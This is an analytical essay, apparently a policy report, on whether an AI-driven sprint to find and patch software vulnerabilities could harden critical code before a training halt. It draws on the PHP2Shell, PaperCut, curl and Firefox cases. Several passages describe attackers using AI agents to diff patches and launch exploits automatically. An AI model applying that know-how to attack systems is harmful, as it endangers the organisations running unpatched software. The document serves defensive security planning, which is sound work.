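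The project had shared the fix confidentially with the companies that distribute PHP, so that users could all update at the same time on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) describes how this plan failed. The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on 20 October, and the project brought the release forward by a day. That evening Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The next morning Chainguard, one of the companies that had the fix in advance, released it more than six hours early. Attackers could then study the fix before most users could get it. The same thing nearly happened in November with the Java flaw, which Calif had also found. Word of it leaked, and the fixes were rushed out the same afternoon.

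The British cyber security agency advised organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not patch immediately. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and the website of Australia's cyber agency went offline, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 34.4 million PHP installations still vulnerable two days after the release, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* gives a far lower estimate of about two million to more than five million machines, and it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from counting different things.

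Attackers tried to use the flaws millions of times within days. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists one attempt that Amazon recorded on a decoy server on 17 October, before both the leak and the fix. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the first confirmed success was also against a decoy. Three weeks after the fix, ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet. Some experts now think the alarm was exaggerated, because the attack is harder to carry out on a real website than in a demonstration. Earlier break-ins may still be discovered.

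The outcome is mildly encouraging for a sprint, because the badly managed release of a patch for a very serious flaw did not lead to a catastrophe. It is less encouraging about the time a sprint would need, because the project knew of the problem for two years and fixed it only after somebody showed how to attack it. A sprint that started with flaws that already had a working attack would have passed over this one in 2024.

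### Patches as a guide for attackers

Chainguard's early release mattered because attackers can compare a patched program with the old version, as they could with wolfSSL. The changed lines tend to point to the flaw, as Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains. This comparison used to be slow, but an AI model does it quickly, partly because it has much less to read than when searching the whole program for an unknown flaw.

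In August and September 2026 an attacker did this to customers of PaperCut, a company whose software manages printers in schools, universities and offices. PaperCut warned on 27 August that criminals were already using an unknown flaw in its product. Greig's *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (2026) reports that information from a university's security team helped the company reproduce the problem. PaperCut released patches on 28 August and a stronger set later that day. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reports that outside researchers found several ways round the patches, and that 47 per cent of the roughly 2,500 installations tracked by the security company Huntress were too old for any patch.

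A new campaign began on 31 August. The attacker, who probably spoke Russian, used hundreds of AI agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents helped to study the patched and unpatched versions of the software, according to Xakep's *Хакер использовал сотни ИИ-агентов для атак на PaperCut* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports findings from GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first victim in under four hours, and at the campaign's peak broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised servers in 395 organisations, more than half of them in education. The attacker gained full control of the internal network in only 12 cases. A person was still in charge, and Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d’agents IA,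 un attaquant a compromis au moins* reports that some organisations saw no further activity for days because the attacker had not decided what to do next.

PaperCut had to release its patches because other criminals were already using the flaws, but a sprint mostly finds flaws that nobody is using yet. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) describes a system that Google reported in November, after finding it on a server that its operator had left unsecured. According to Google, the system watches for patches to popular website software, compares the versions, writes an attack and launches it, all without a person approving any step. A sprint that published thousands of patches would give such systems thousands of new leads.

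A patch is still worth releasing if it reduces the expected number of exposed systems. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would find and use the flaw if there were no patch. Let *q* be the chance that they use it against unpatched systems after a patch is released, and let *u* be the share of systems that have not installed the patch when the attack comes. The patch helps if *q* × *u* is smaller than *p*. If *q* is 80 per cent and *p* is 20 per cent, more than three-quarters of systems must install the patch before the attack for it to help. If *p* is instead 70 per cent, only more than an eighth must do so.

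How soon maintainers should release a fix depends a lot on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves, which has become more likely. The OpenSSH developers say they have "seen a number of cases" in which a different researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified, and they now release fixes more often. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP problem on the same day. If attackers search as well as these researchers do, keeping a flaw secret protects users only briefly, and maintainers should usually patch it. They have more reason to wait until users are ready to update quickly if only the most restricted models can find the flaw. Maintainers could also release several fixes together so that administrators have fewer updates to test, though the OpenSSH developers now do this less.

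If the halt began just after the sprint had released most of its patches, attackers could use existing models to exploit a large number of published flaws on machines that users had not yet patched, such as old print servers. The patches need to come out early enough for users to install them before the trigger.

### Automated patching and faster updates

The best reply is that AI can also write, test and install patches, removing the slow human steps. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested part of this idea in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted the flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and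 produced patches for 11.

Patching four-fifths of the flaws found is far better than Glasswing's 12 per cent, and today's models are much stronger than those of 2025. But the contest left out the hardest parts, which are getting maintainers to decide whether a patch fits the future of the project and getting users to install it. In the PHP case, the developers had several possible fixes in 2024 but had not agreed on which to accept. A model could have written more options without bringing them any closer to agreement. It might have helped more by testing each option against thousands of existing PHP programs to show the developers how much it would break.

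For simpler flaws, many Glasswing partners already have Mythos Preview write patches and check new code before release. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, now lets paying customers install security patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them. Customers get the patches sooner but have to do the testing themselves, and the restart loops of April show what can go wrong even with patches that a large company has released in the normal way. Early access would suit a customer who can first try a patch on a spare copy of the system.

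Delivery is also improving. Oracle has moved from quarterly security updates to monthly ones. When a patch cannot be installed at once, a filter in front of the system can sometimes block the known attacks. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, provided such filters for the PHP flaws to all its customers, including those who pay nothing. Filters catch only the attacks their developers anticipated, but they can protect millions of sites within hours and give site owners time to update.

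With enough money for reviewers and maintainers, these methods could plausibly finish a sprint within a year or so for browsers, cloud services and the current products of large companies. Open-source projects would need to patch several times faster than they do now, which is ambitious but not absurd, given how much faster companies fix their own code. Old installations are harder to secure because some have no patch available. This was true of nearly half the PaperCut servers that Huntress tracked. SonicWall, which makes firewalls, is telling customers who still use one of its older generations to replace the devices immediately. Securing such systems would require paying for upgrades and new equipment or persuading the owners to disconnect them from the internet, and a better model does little to speed up either.

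## Whether the gains last as code changes

Even if the sprint succeeds and users install its patches, programmers will keep changing the software, and some of their changes will introduce new flaws. Fixing a few hundred flaws will barely reduce an attacker's chance of finding another if the program contains a practically unlimited number. If the number is limited, fixing them helps, but new code may bring the total back up within a few years.

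### Whether a program runs out of flaws

If fixing flaws leaves fewer to find, people should find fewer and fewer in a given version of a program as that version ages. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for this decline in a May 2003 copy of a US government index of known flaws. He took programs with at least 20 listed flaws and dated each flaw by the release of the earliest version that contained it. This left 1,391 flaws.

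Rescorla analyzed four operating systems separately, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no reliable downward trend in flaw discoveries for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared, from 1997 to 2000, discoveries fell clearly only for those from 1999. The pooled data did show a decline, but he warned that pooling exaggerates it, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have any five-year-old flaws. Even the pooled data imply that the stock of flaws takes years to halve. Rescorla gives about 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and his fitted exponential curve gives 2.8. He concluded that he could not rule out that the stock was not shrinking at all.

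This does not show that there was no decline. Rescorla had between 39 and 111 flaws for each operating system, too few to rule out a slow decline, and the index often recorded the affected versions wrongly. His doubts also applied only to routine searches for familiar kinds of flaw. He thought that research into finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile, and a sprint with AI models is much closer to that.

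In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter dated flaws more accurately by reading back through old versions of the code until they found the one that introduced each flaw. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority, because anyone can inspect every change ever made to it. They covered fifteen versions over 7.5 years from May 1998 and counted 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in the first version they studied.

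People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. In the one statistical model that fitted the reports well, the rate fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, by which time people had found an estimated 68 per cent of the old flaws. So OpenBSD's old flaws seem to have been running out, but slowly, since finding half of them took at least 2.6 years. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had earlier suggested a faster decline, based on less data, but Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the slower result.

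OpenBSD is a favourable case, which is partly why Ozment and Schechter chose it. They reasoned that if its flaws weren't running out, those of less careful projects presumably weren't either. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. In both programs, the number of known flaws per million lines generally fell in the code that each version inherited from the one before. The most recent versions may look better than they are, because people have had less time to find their flaws.

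A fall in reports could also mean that fewer people were looking. None of these researchers could measure how many people searched the code, or for how long. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's code changed in proportion to the number of fixes. The additional people may have found more flaws, or they may have joined because there were more flaws to fix.

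AI makes this easier to test. Defenders can run the same model, with the same harness and computing budget, over the same code before and after a round of patches. If the later run finds far fewer flaws, waning interest among searchers can't be the reason. Defenders should do this routinely during a sprint, because it would show which projects are running out of findable flaws and which need more work.

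Another clue is that different people sometimes find the same flaw, as happened with one of the PHP flaws and several times in OpenSSH. This would almost never happen if the number of flaws were practically unlimited and people found them in random order. Rescorla suggests it could happen even if flaws hardly run out, because a few may be obvious enough for everyone to find while a large number remain that almost nobody finds. In that case, a sprint could still do a lot of good by removing the flaws that attackers are most likely to find. But it would find fewer flaws as it went on, and maintainers might wrongly conclude that the code was nearly clean.

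The evidence favours slow depletion of flaws. The OpenBSD results rest on better dates than Rescorla's, and the longer study is consistent with them. But depletion at the speed of the 1990s and 2000s would not be complete before a halt. The sprint has to be much faster than ordinary flaw-hunting, and its gains have to last as new code is added.

### Where new flaws come from

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated how much time passed between the code change that introduced a flaw and the one that fixed it, using 5,914 catalogued flaws from eleven open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and PHP. Most of the flaws had no recorded starting date, so they estimated it from the age of the lines that the fix altered. When they tested this method on 1,171 flaws of known origin, its estimates for single flaws were often wrong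 by years, but the errors largely cancelled out, and the average lifetime was only 117 days too long.

On average, a flaw had been in the code for about four years when someone fixed it, and half had been there for less than 2.9 years. The average was around two years for Chromium, the code on which Google's Chrome browser is built, seven for the cryptography library OpenSSL and nearly eight for PHP. The ages roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which flaws become steadily rarer with age.

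The average age of the flaws that people fixed also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think programmers were probably adding flaws at least about as fast as they fixed them, because the distribution of ages stayed exponential. If programmers had been adding fewer flaws than before, the average age could also have risen, but young flaws should have become a smaller share of the total, changing the shape of the distribution. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because the data include only flaws that somebody found and catalogued.

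More encouragingly, they report that vulnerable code is younger on average than code in general, and that the gap has widened in Chromium. Some old parts of these programs may have matured enough that people now rarely find flaws in them.

Alexopoulos and colleagues' data also cover the nearest precedent for a sprint, the spread of modern fuzzing tools from about 2016. In Linux, they did not find the average age of flaws rising and then falling, as one might expect if a new automatic method first turned up many old flaws and then caught new ones quickly. The code that handles USB devices shows why. A researcher reported a batch of flaws there in 2017 and another in 2019 after resuming the work. Another team used a different technique and found still more, in versions that people had already fuzzed extensively. This USB work uncovered two of the oldest flaws in the data, each around 13 years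 old.

The comparison may understate how much fuzzing has achieved, because one Linux fuzzer has led to more than 3,000 fixes, most of which never got a catalogue number and so do not appear in the data. But the USB case suggests that a single pass with a new tool, even a very good one, will leave flaws that a slightly different tool, such as a better harness built after the halt, could find.

#### New code and old code

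Google (2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same study. It says that flaws have a half-life and that the vast majority are in new or recently modified code. Google had already found that in Android, its phone operating system, memory-safety flaws (mistakes that let a program read or write memory it should not touch) become rarer as code ages.

Half of the flaws in the study had been in the code for more than 2.9 years, so many were not recent. New code is still a good place to start. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite the fuzzing researchers Zhu and Böhme, who concluded that someone with limited resources should fuzz recently changed code first. Alexopoulos's team agrees only in part, because fuzzers still find very old flaws, and those can affect many old systems. A sprint should therefore search old code thoroughly at least once, and later work can concentrate on changes.

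The amount of new code programmers write is a poor guide to how many flaws they add. In OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter found no statistically significant relationship between the two, though they had only eight versions to compare. The code added in version 2.4 had 33 known flaws per million lines, four times the rate in the original code, while the code added in version 2.9 had fewer than 2. Version 2.4 added encryption software, which probably drew more attention from people looking for flaws. Shi and colleagues found similarly erratic figures over the longer period. They conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones, even though the programs as a whole have improved.

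The sprint could add new flaws. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that developers with heavy workloads make most of the code changes that contribute to flaws, often during maintenance. A sprint gives already overloaded developers more urgent maintenance, which is another reason to pay for extra maintainers and reviewers.

#### Code written by AI

AI changes how fast people write software as well as how fast they can search it for flaws. The number of new flaws that reach users each year is the amount of new code, multiplied by the flaws per line, multiplied by the share of those flaws that checks before release miss. If AI doubles the amount of new code, the number of flaws reaching users also doubles unless the code is better or the checks catch more. To offset that doubling, the number of flaws per line that get through must fall by half, or by a third if output rises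 by only half.

Such improvements are possible because AI models can also check new code before release, as they already do for many Glasswing partners. But companies make money from new features, so they have a reason to pay for more code even if no one pays to check it. Human reviewers may also read less carefully when they have twice as much to read.

A halt on training would not stop the growth in AI-written code. Existing models could still write software, more companies would adopt them, and better harnesses would let each programmer produce more. Estimates of how long the sprint's gains will last should therefore allow for code being added faster after the halt than before it.

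### How quickly the gains would fade

A simple model with illustrative numbers helps show how these rates interact. Let *V* be the number of findable flaws in some body of critical software. Each year, programmers add *a* new flaws, and people find and remove a share *r* of the existing ones. *V* then changes by *a* − *rV* per year and settles at *V* = *a*/*r*, where additions and removals balance.

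With *a* = 100 and *r* = 0.1, *V* settles at 1,000. This value of *r* roughly matches OpenBSD, where reports of old flaws fell by about 10 per cent a year. However, Ozment and Schechter found that exponential models like this one fitted their data badly. *r* would be higher, averaging about 0.15, if people really had found 68 per cent of OpenBSD's old flaws in 7.5 years, and an average lifetime of four years corresponds to nearly 0.25.

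Now suppose that a sprint cuts the 1,000 flaws to 200, and that everyone then goes back to working as before. In the following year programmers add about 100 flaws while people remove only 20 or so, because a tenth of a small number is small. After *t* years the number of flaws is

*V*(*t*) = 1,000 − 800*e*^(−0.1*t*).

This gives 407 flaws after three years, and half of the sprint's gain is lost after 6.9 years. The table compares this with cases in which either rate changes after the sprint.

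| After the sprint | *V* after 3 years | *V* after 10 years | *V* eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates as before (*a* = 100, *r* = 0.1) | 407 | 706 | 1,000 |
| Faster removal (*a* = 100, *r* = 0.5) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Twice as many new flaws (*a* = 200, *r* = 0.1) | 667 | 1,338 | 2,000 |
| Both changes (*a* = 200, *r* = 0.5) | 355 | 399 | 400 |

If programmers add flaws twice as fast and nobody searches any harder, the software returns to its pre-sprint level of 1,000 flaws after 5.9 years and then keeps getting worse. If existing models keep scanning the code, so that *r* rises to 0.5, the number stays at 200. With both changes, it rises from 200 to 400, still far below 1,000.

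Faster removal would eventually achieve most of the reduction in flaws without any sprint. Starting from 1,000 flaws with *r* = 0.5, the number falls to 379 after three years and 205 after ten. The sprint's advantage over this path halves every 1.4 years. The sprint reduces flaws sooner, which matters if a dangerous period is about to begin, but upkeep determines how secure the software is in the long run.

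The sprint's value therefore depends heavily on the length of the halt. In a two-year halt, the sprint's gains would last through most of it even without further work, and there would be 345 flaws at the end. In a halt of many years, which Lifland thinks would be needed, the sprint matters less than what maintainers do each year afterwards.

Keeping the number of flaws at 200 may also be easier than it sounds. Before the sprint, people removed 100 of the 1,000 flaws each year. Holding the number at 200 also means removing 100 a year, though that is now half of the total instead of a tenth. Maintainers therefore write as many patches as before, but finding the flaws takes much more searching because they are scarcer. This suits AI quite well, since searching is the step it speeds up most. The difficult part is making the 800 extra repairs during the sprint.

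The model treats all flaws as equally dangerous, although an attacker may need only one. It also treats them as equally easy to find, although the 200 left after a sprint are probably harder to find than the 800 removed. Raising *r* to 0.5 might therefore take much more computing time than it would if all flaws were equally easy to find. *V* also excludes flaws that only a stronger AI model could find.

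### Which kinds of hardening last longest

The sprint can do more than fix flaws one at a time. The table ranks four kinds of hardening by how long their benefits are likely to last, starting with the most durable.

| Kind of hardening | What it achieves | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring old code without replacing it | Removes every flaw in that code, known or unknown | Someone brings the code back |
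| Removing a whole class of flaw | Stops programmers from adding flaws of that kind | Programmers return to unsafe methods |
| Isolating components | Limits what an attacker gains from a flaw | New connections between components, or a flaw in the barrier |
| Fixing single flaws | Removes one way in | New code with new flaws |

Retirement ranks first because nobody can exploit a program that is no longer there. It works best for features that hardly anyone uses and for devices that no longer get patches, such as the old SonicWall firewalls. But most old code still does something useful, so somebody has to write a replacement, which may at first contain more flaws because it is new. When it does, retirement no longer ranks first, and the security gain depends largely on how programmers write the new version.

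Android is the best evidence for removing a whole class of flaw. Around 2019, its developers began writing more new code in memory-safe languages such as Rust, which prevent most memory-safety mistakes. According to The Hacker News (2025), the number of these flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. This fall of more than three-quarters is about as large as the sprint's in the model, and it took five years. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws have since dropped below 20 per cent of all Android's flaws for the first time.

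Google did not have to rewrite the old code. Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here’s why* explains that the company decided against it after a simulation based on research into how long flaws last. The amount of memory-unsafe code even grew for a time. In SecurityWeek, Arghire quotes Google's explanation that "once we turn off the tap of new vulnerabilities, they decrease exponentially". In the model's terms, Google reduced *a* for one kind of flaw and let ordinary repairs deal with the old ones. The old flaws disappear only if people keep finding and fixing them, which Google can afford to pay for and many open-source projects cannot.

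Vander Stoep says that Android's Rust code has about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. The Rust code is newer on average, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that could hardly explain so large a difference. Google's programmers also undid Rust changes only a quarter as often as C and C++ changes, and spent 25 per cent less time reviewing them. If other projects see similar savings, they will have a reason to keep using Rust after the sprint's money runs out.

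Removing memory-safety flaws leaves the other kinds, which made up more than four-fifths of Android's flaws by 2025. Rust would have helped with the sort of memory-management problem that PHP had in 2026, but probably not with the wolfSSL flaw. The wolfSSL code lacked some checks on signatures, and a programmer can leave out a check in any language.

Isolation means dividing a program so that an attacker who takes over one part can't easily reach the rest. It ranks below removing a class of flaw because the flaws remain, and because programmers tend to add connections between components as they add features. But unlike a patch, it can help against flaws that nobody has found yet. OpenBSD's developers used related safeguards, such as randomising where programs store data in memory, to make flaws less damaging. Ozment and Schechter could not include these safeguards in their count, and they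 warn that they may have underestimated how much OpenBSD improved. Isolation would not have helped much with the wolfSSL flaw, because the compromised component was the one that determined whom to trust.

Single fixes are the least durable of these gains, although a fix can survive for a long time in code that nobody changes. At least 61 per cent of the lines in the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied were the same as 7.5 years earlier. In code that changes often, programmers can undo a fix by accident. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux flaw that one programmer introduced in 2015. Another removed it about a year later while tidying the code, apparently without realising that it was a security problem, and six months after that, a change that added a function brought the flaw back. A test that checks for the flaw every time the code changes would prevent this,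 and an AI model that finds and patches a flaw could also write the test.

Single fixes are also the quickest to make, so they will probably make up most of any sprint. Moving a project to a new language or dividing it into isolated parts takes longer, and Google needed several years to reduce Android's memory-safety flaws. But a sprint could start these changes in the most important projects. AI can reduce the effort by translating old code and testing whether the new version behaves the same way, though maintainers still have to accept the result.

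### What has to continue after the sprint

Searching new code for flaws before its release is the most important work to continue. It keeps *a* low, and it takes less work than fixing the same flaws later, because users don't have to install a patch. Large companies will probably do it without help, but many open-source projects will need someone to pay for the computing time and for a person to sort through the results.

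Maintainers also need to search old code again whenever harnesses improve. The repeated discoveries in Linux's USB code suggest that repeat searches will be worthwhile even without a better model. Projects could check whether they are keeping up with new flaws by running the same search every few months and comparing the number of flaws it finds. A rising number would mean that programmers were adding flaws faster than anyone was removing them.

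This work needs funding for as long as the halt lasts. Brundage's programme would end within five years. If the search for flaws ended then but the halt continued, the number of flaws would start to rise again, and attackers would still have their models and improving tools. A permanent fund that pays for maintainers, reviewers and computing time would suit the plan better than a large grant with an end date.

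Maintainers also need to keep their access to the best existing models. A halt on training allows this, but another order like the US Commerce Department's would cut many of them off without slowing attackers who have open-weight or stolen models.

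## Whether hardened software withstands attackers after the halt

After the halt, attackers would search code that defenders had already searched with the same models. The software's safety would then depend on which vulnerabilities the defenders missed, and on how many of these the attackers could find by searching differently or for longer.

### What makes a flaw findable

The flaws a search finds depend on the model, the harness around it and the computing budget. A halt limits the model but not the harness or the budget, so searches can keep finding more flaws after the halt, though probably more slowly than if new models kept arriving.

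The set of findable flaws has no sharp boundary. What a model reads and which possible flaws it investigates are partly random, so two runs with the same model, harness and budget can find different flaws. It is more accurate to assign each flaw a probability of being found in a given search, and to call it findable when that probability is high enough to matter.

The main argument for combining a sprint with a halt is that each makes the other more effective. Without a halt, a stronger model exposes new flaws after the sprint. If training halts with no sprint beforehand, attackers still have today's models and the many programs those models can break into. When a halt follows a sprint, defenders have already used the attackers' best model on the same code and fixed the flaws it finds easily, and no stronger model arrives to find the rest.

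This argument assumes that the model matters more than the harness and the budget. It also assumes that repeated searches with one model eventually stop finding new vulnerabilities, because otherwise defenders could never finish. Firefox provides some evidence about the first assumption, and curl provides some about both.

### Firefox and OpenBSD

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's account of using Anthropic's models to find flaws. Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, which led to 271 fixes in Firefox 150, about twelve times as many.

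Some of the increase may have come from the way Mozilla used the model. Its team had been working on these searches since February and had built a harness that gave the model tools and automatically checked its findings. Mozilla considers the harness central to the result. But Opus had already found some of the easier flaws, so those left for Mythos Preview were harder to find. The model probably made a large difference, but measuring it would require running both models in the same harness on the same code.

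If training had stopped just before Mythos Preview, most of the 271 flaws might have stayed hidden from ordinary attackers for years, but they would not have been safe from the best human hackers. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. No human team could have found all 271 so quickly, but an intelligence agency would need fewer to break into one journalist's browser.

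Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, calls the defects "finite" and thinks defenders can "finally find them all". Any program has a finite number of defects because it has a finite amount of code. Even if new code added no flaws, finding them all would depend on whether existing models can find the last few. Holley's view would gain support if repeated Mythos Preview searches of later Firefox versions found fewer defects each time.

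Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, the operating system that Ozment and Schechter studied. It dates from about 1999, near the start of their study period, and was missed in all the searching that they counted. This doesn't contradict their finding that OpenBSD's old flaws were slowly running out, because their estimate allowed for many undiscovered ones. But it shows that code can still contain flaws even if people have found none in it for a long time.

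### Repeated scans of curl

curl is a better test of whether searches run dry, because several groups have scanned it with AI one after another and Stenberg has published what they found. It is a fairly small program, with 176,000 lines of code, and its maintainers had tested it heavily for years. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI tools from OpenAI and the security companies AISLE and ZeroPath had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities.

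The first Mythos Preview scan of curl, on 6 May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that the maintainers accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. They judged another an ordinary bug and the other three false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", since the model did not seem much better than the tools he had used before. That may be too harsh because, as he acknowledges, the earlier tools had already found the easier flaws.

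A few weeks later an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and listed 22 issues. In his weekly email of 12 June, Stenberg wrote that the maintainers had so far accepted one of them as a vulnerability, and that the number of vulnerabilities waiting for publication had risen from 13 to 18 in a week. That rise suggests that curl was not running out of findable flaws, even though two strong searches in a row had each produced only one vulnerability.

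A similar but sharper contrast between tools appeared in August. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's tool, Codex Security, showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its system on curl, and by the next day Stenberg gave the score as Mythos 0, AISLE 29. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, says that the maintainers accepted six of AISLE's reports as vulnerabilities within days, all of low severity. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that he was seeing the same thing there.

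AISLE sells this service, so Fort has an interest in the comparison. The comparison is still fairly good evidence because the other companies' results were public before AISLE reported anything and the maintainers decided which reports counted. Fort attributes the result to AISLE's system rather than to any one model. He doesn't say which models the system ran or how much computing time it used, so those may explain part of the difference.

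AISLE credits a further audit with 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities in curl's October release. In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent the 45 reports that Stenberg was still working through when he gave his early tally. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* reports that the maintainers found five vulnerabilities, all low severity, and 36 ordinary bugs in the whole batch. In April Stenberg had guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but the maintainers had confirmed 81 by November.

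The totals are a poor measure of how many flaws remain, since they also depend on how many people are looking. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July, to get some rest, and have since become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, suggests a better measure, the age of the flaws found. If the tools were finding nearly every flaw, the old ones would soon be gone and only recent ones would turn up. In April the average age had not started to fall.

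Any fall since then appears small. The list of flaws that curl (2026) publishes includes one, fixed in June, that dates from version 7.7, which is about 25 years old. It let the program reuse a connection after the user had changed their authentication settings. The list also shows that at least eight of the flaws fixed in October had been in the code since version 8.7.0 or earlier, so they were there when Mythos Preview scanned it in May. One was in the code for FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, which the May scan had covered in "full depth" according to its own report.

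Nearly all the flaws in curl were minor, and many of the recent ones depend on combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use, so they don't show that curl is easy to attack. The exception is CVE-2026-92392, a high-severity flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic found with OSS Scanner in September. Stenberg notes that curl had published only two others of that severity since 2021. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The upload would have to be about the right size, and the attacker would need to know a lot about how the victim's system arranges its memory. Stenberg thinks an attempt would most likely cause a crash.

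Curl seems much harder to exploit than it used to be, but still far from free of flaws. Its case also shows that an empty result from one scanner is a bad reason to stop a sprint, even when the scanner uses one of the best models in the world. Curl is a favourable case, because most critical software has had far less testing and its remaining flaws are probably more serious.

### Why a remainder survives

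A simple calculation shows why defenders miss things even when attackers have exactly the same model. Suppose that each scan finds any given flaw with probability 0.3, independently of earlier scans. After *d* scans by defenders, the share of the original flaws still in the code is 0.7^*d*. Five scans leave 0.7^5, or 17 per cent, so defenders have found 83 per cent. An attacker who then scans *a* times finds

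0.7^*d* × (1 − 0.7^*a*)

of the original flaws. One scan finds 5 per cent of them and five scans find 14 per cent. The attacker can never find more than the 17 per cent that remain, however much they spend.

An attacker may need to find only five per cent of the serious flaws a program started with. If it started with 100, a single scan by an attacker after the sprint would find five on average and almost certainly at least one. If it started with ten, the chance of finding at least one would be about 40 per cent. Defenders would have to scan the program that started with 100 flaws 16 times to bring that chance below 10 per cent. That is reasonable for important code if each scan costs little, although people would still have to check and fix what the scans found. Fewer scans might be enough for a browser, where attackers often need several flaws at once because one part of the program confines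 another.

This calculation assumes that scans are independent, which is doubtful, because a model that overlooks a subtle flaw once will probably overlook it again for the same reason. If half the flaws are easy, with a 55 per cent chance of being found in each scan, and half are hard, with a 5 per cent chance, the average is still 30 per cent. The table compares the two cases after five scans by defenders. In the last two rows, the attacker has a better harness that raises the average chance of finding a flaw to 42.5 per cent. In the second case, the improvement comes entirely from the hard flaws, whose chance of being found rises from 5 to 30 per cent.

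| Share of the original flaws | All equally hard to find | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| Left after five scans by defenders | 17% | 40% |
| Found by one attacker scan, same harness | 5% | 2% |
| Found by five attacker scans, same harness | 14% | 10% |
| Found by one attacker scan, better harness | 7% | 12% |
| Found by five attacker scans, better harness | 16% | 33% |

The sprint leaves more than twice as many flaws in the code when they differ in difficulty than when they are all equally hard to find, yet an attacker who searches the way the defenders did finds fewer. The danger comes from attackers who search differently. A better harness barely increases what they find when flaws are equally hard, but more than triples it when difficulty varies. These numbers are only illustrative, but the results from curl look more like the case where difficulty varies, since a third scanner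 immediately found more flaws after two others had stopped finding any.

Defenders can use this too. In the second case, suppose they run the usual harness three times, then use the last two scans on a harness with the opposite strengths, which finds the hard flaws 55 per cent of the time and the easy ones 5 per cent. The share of flaws left falls from 40 to 13 per cent, for the same number of scans. Real harnesses won't complement each other so neatly, but a sprint should still pay several competing teams to search rather than give the whole job to whichever company has the strongest model.

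### What would still improve for attackers

The most obvious improvement would be in harnesses. AISLE says it made its system much better in the late summer of 2026, and the flood of curl reports followed. Defenders also publish a lot of what they learn. Anthropic reports that Cisco has released the specification of its search system so that others can build similar ones. The specification is useful to hospitals and software companies, but attackers can read it too.

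People would also get better at using existing models. Stenberg expects researchers to find new ways of prompting them that reveal more flaws. One method is already common. Whenever curl announces a set of flaws, what Stenberg calls an "army of AI-using researchers" gives the fixes to their models and looks for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. Installing the fixes doesn't protect users against flaws found this way, because those flaws haven't been fixed yet. Maintainers should therefore search for similar mistakes before they publish a fix, although this takes time when they have the least to spare.

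Computing budgets would probably grow as well. Running an existing model tends to get cheaper as chips and software improve, so the same money would buy more scans each year. The calculation above suggests that extra scans matter less than it might seem when they only repeat earlier ones. Attackers gain more if they spend the money on trying many different approaches or on searching programs that defenders never searched.

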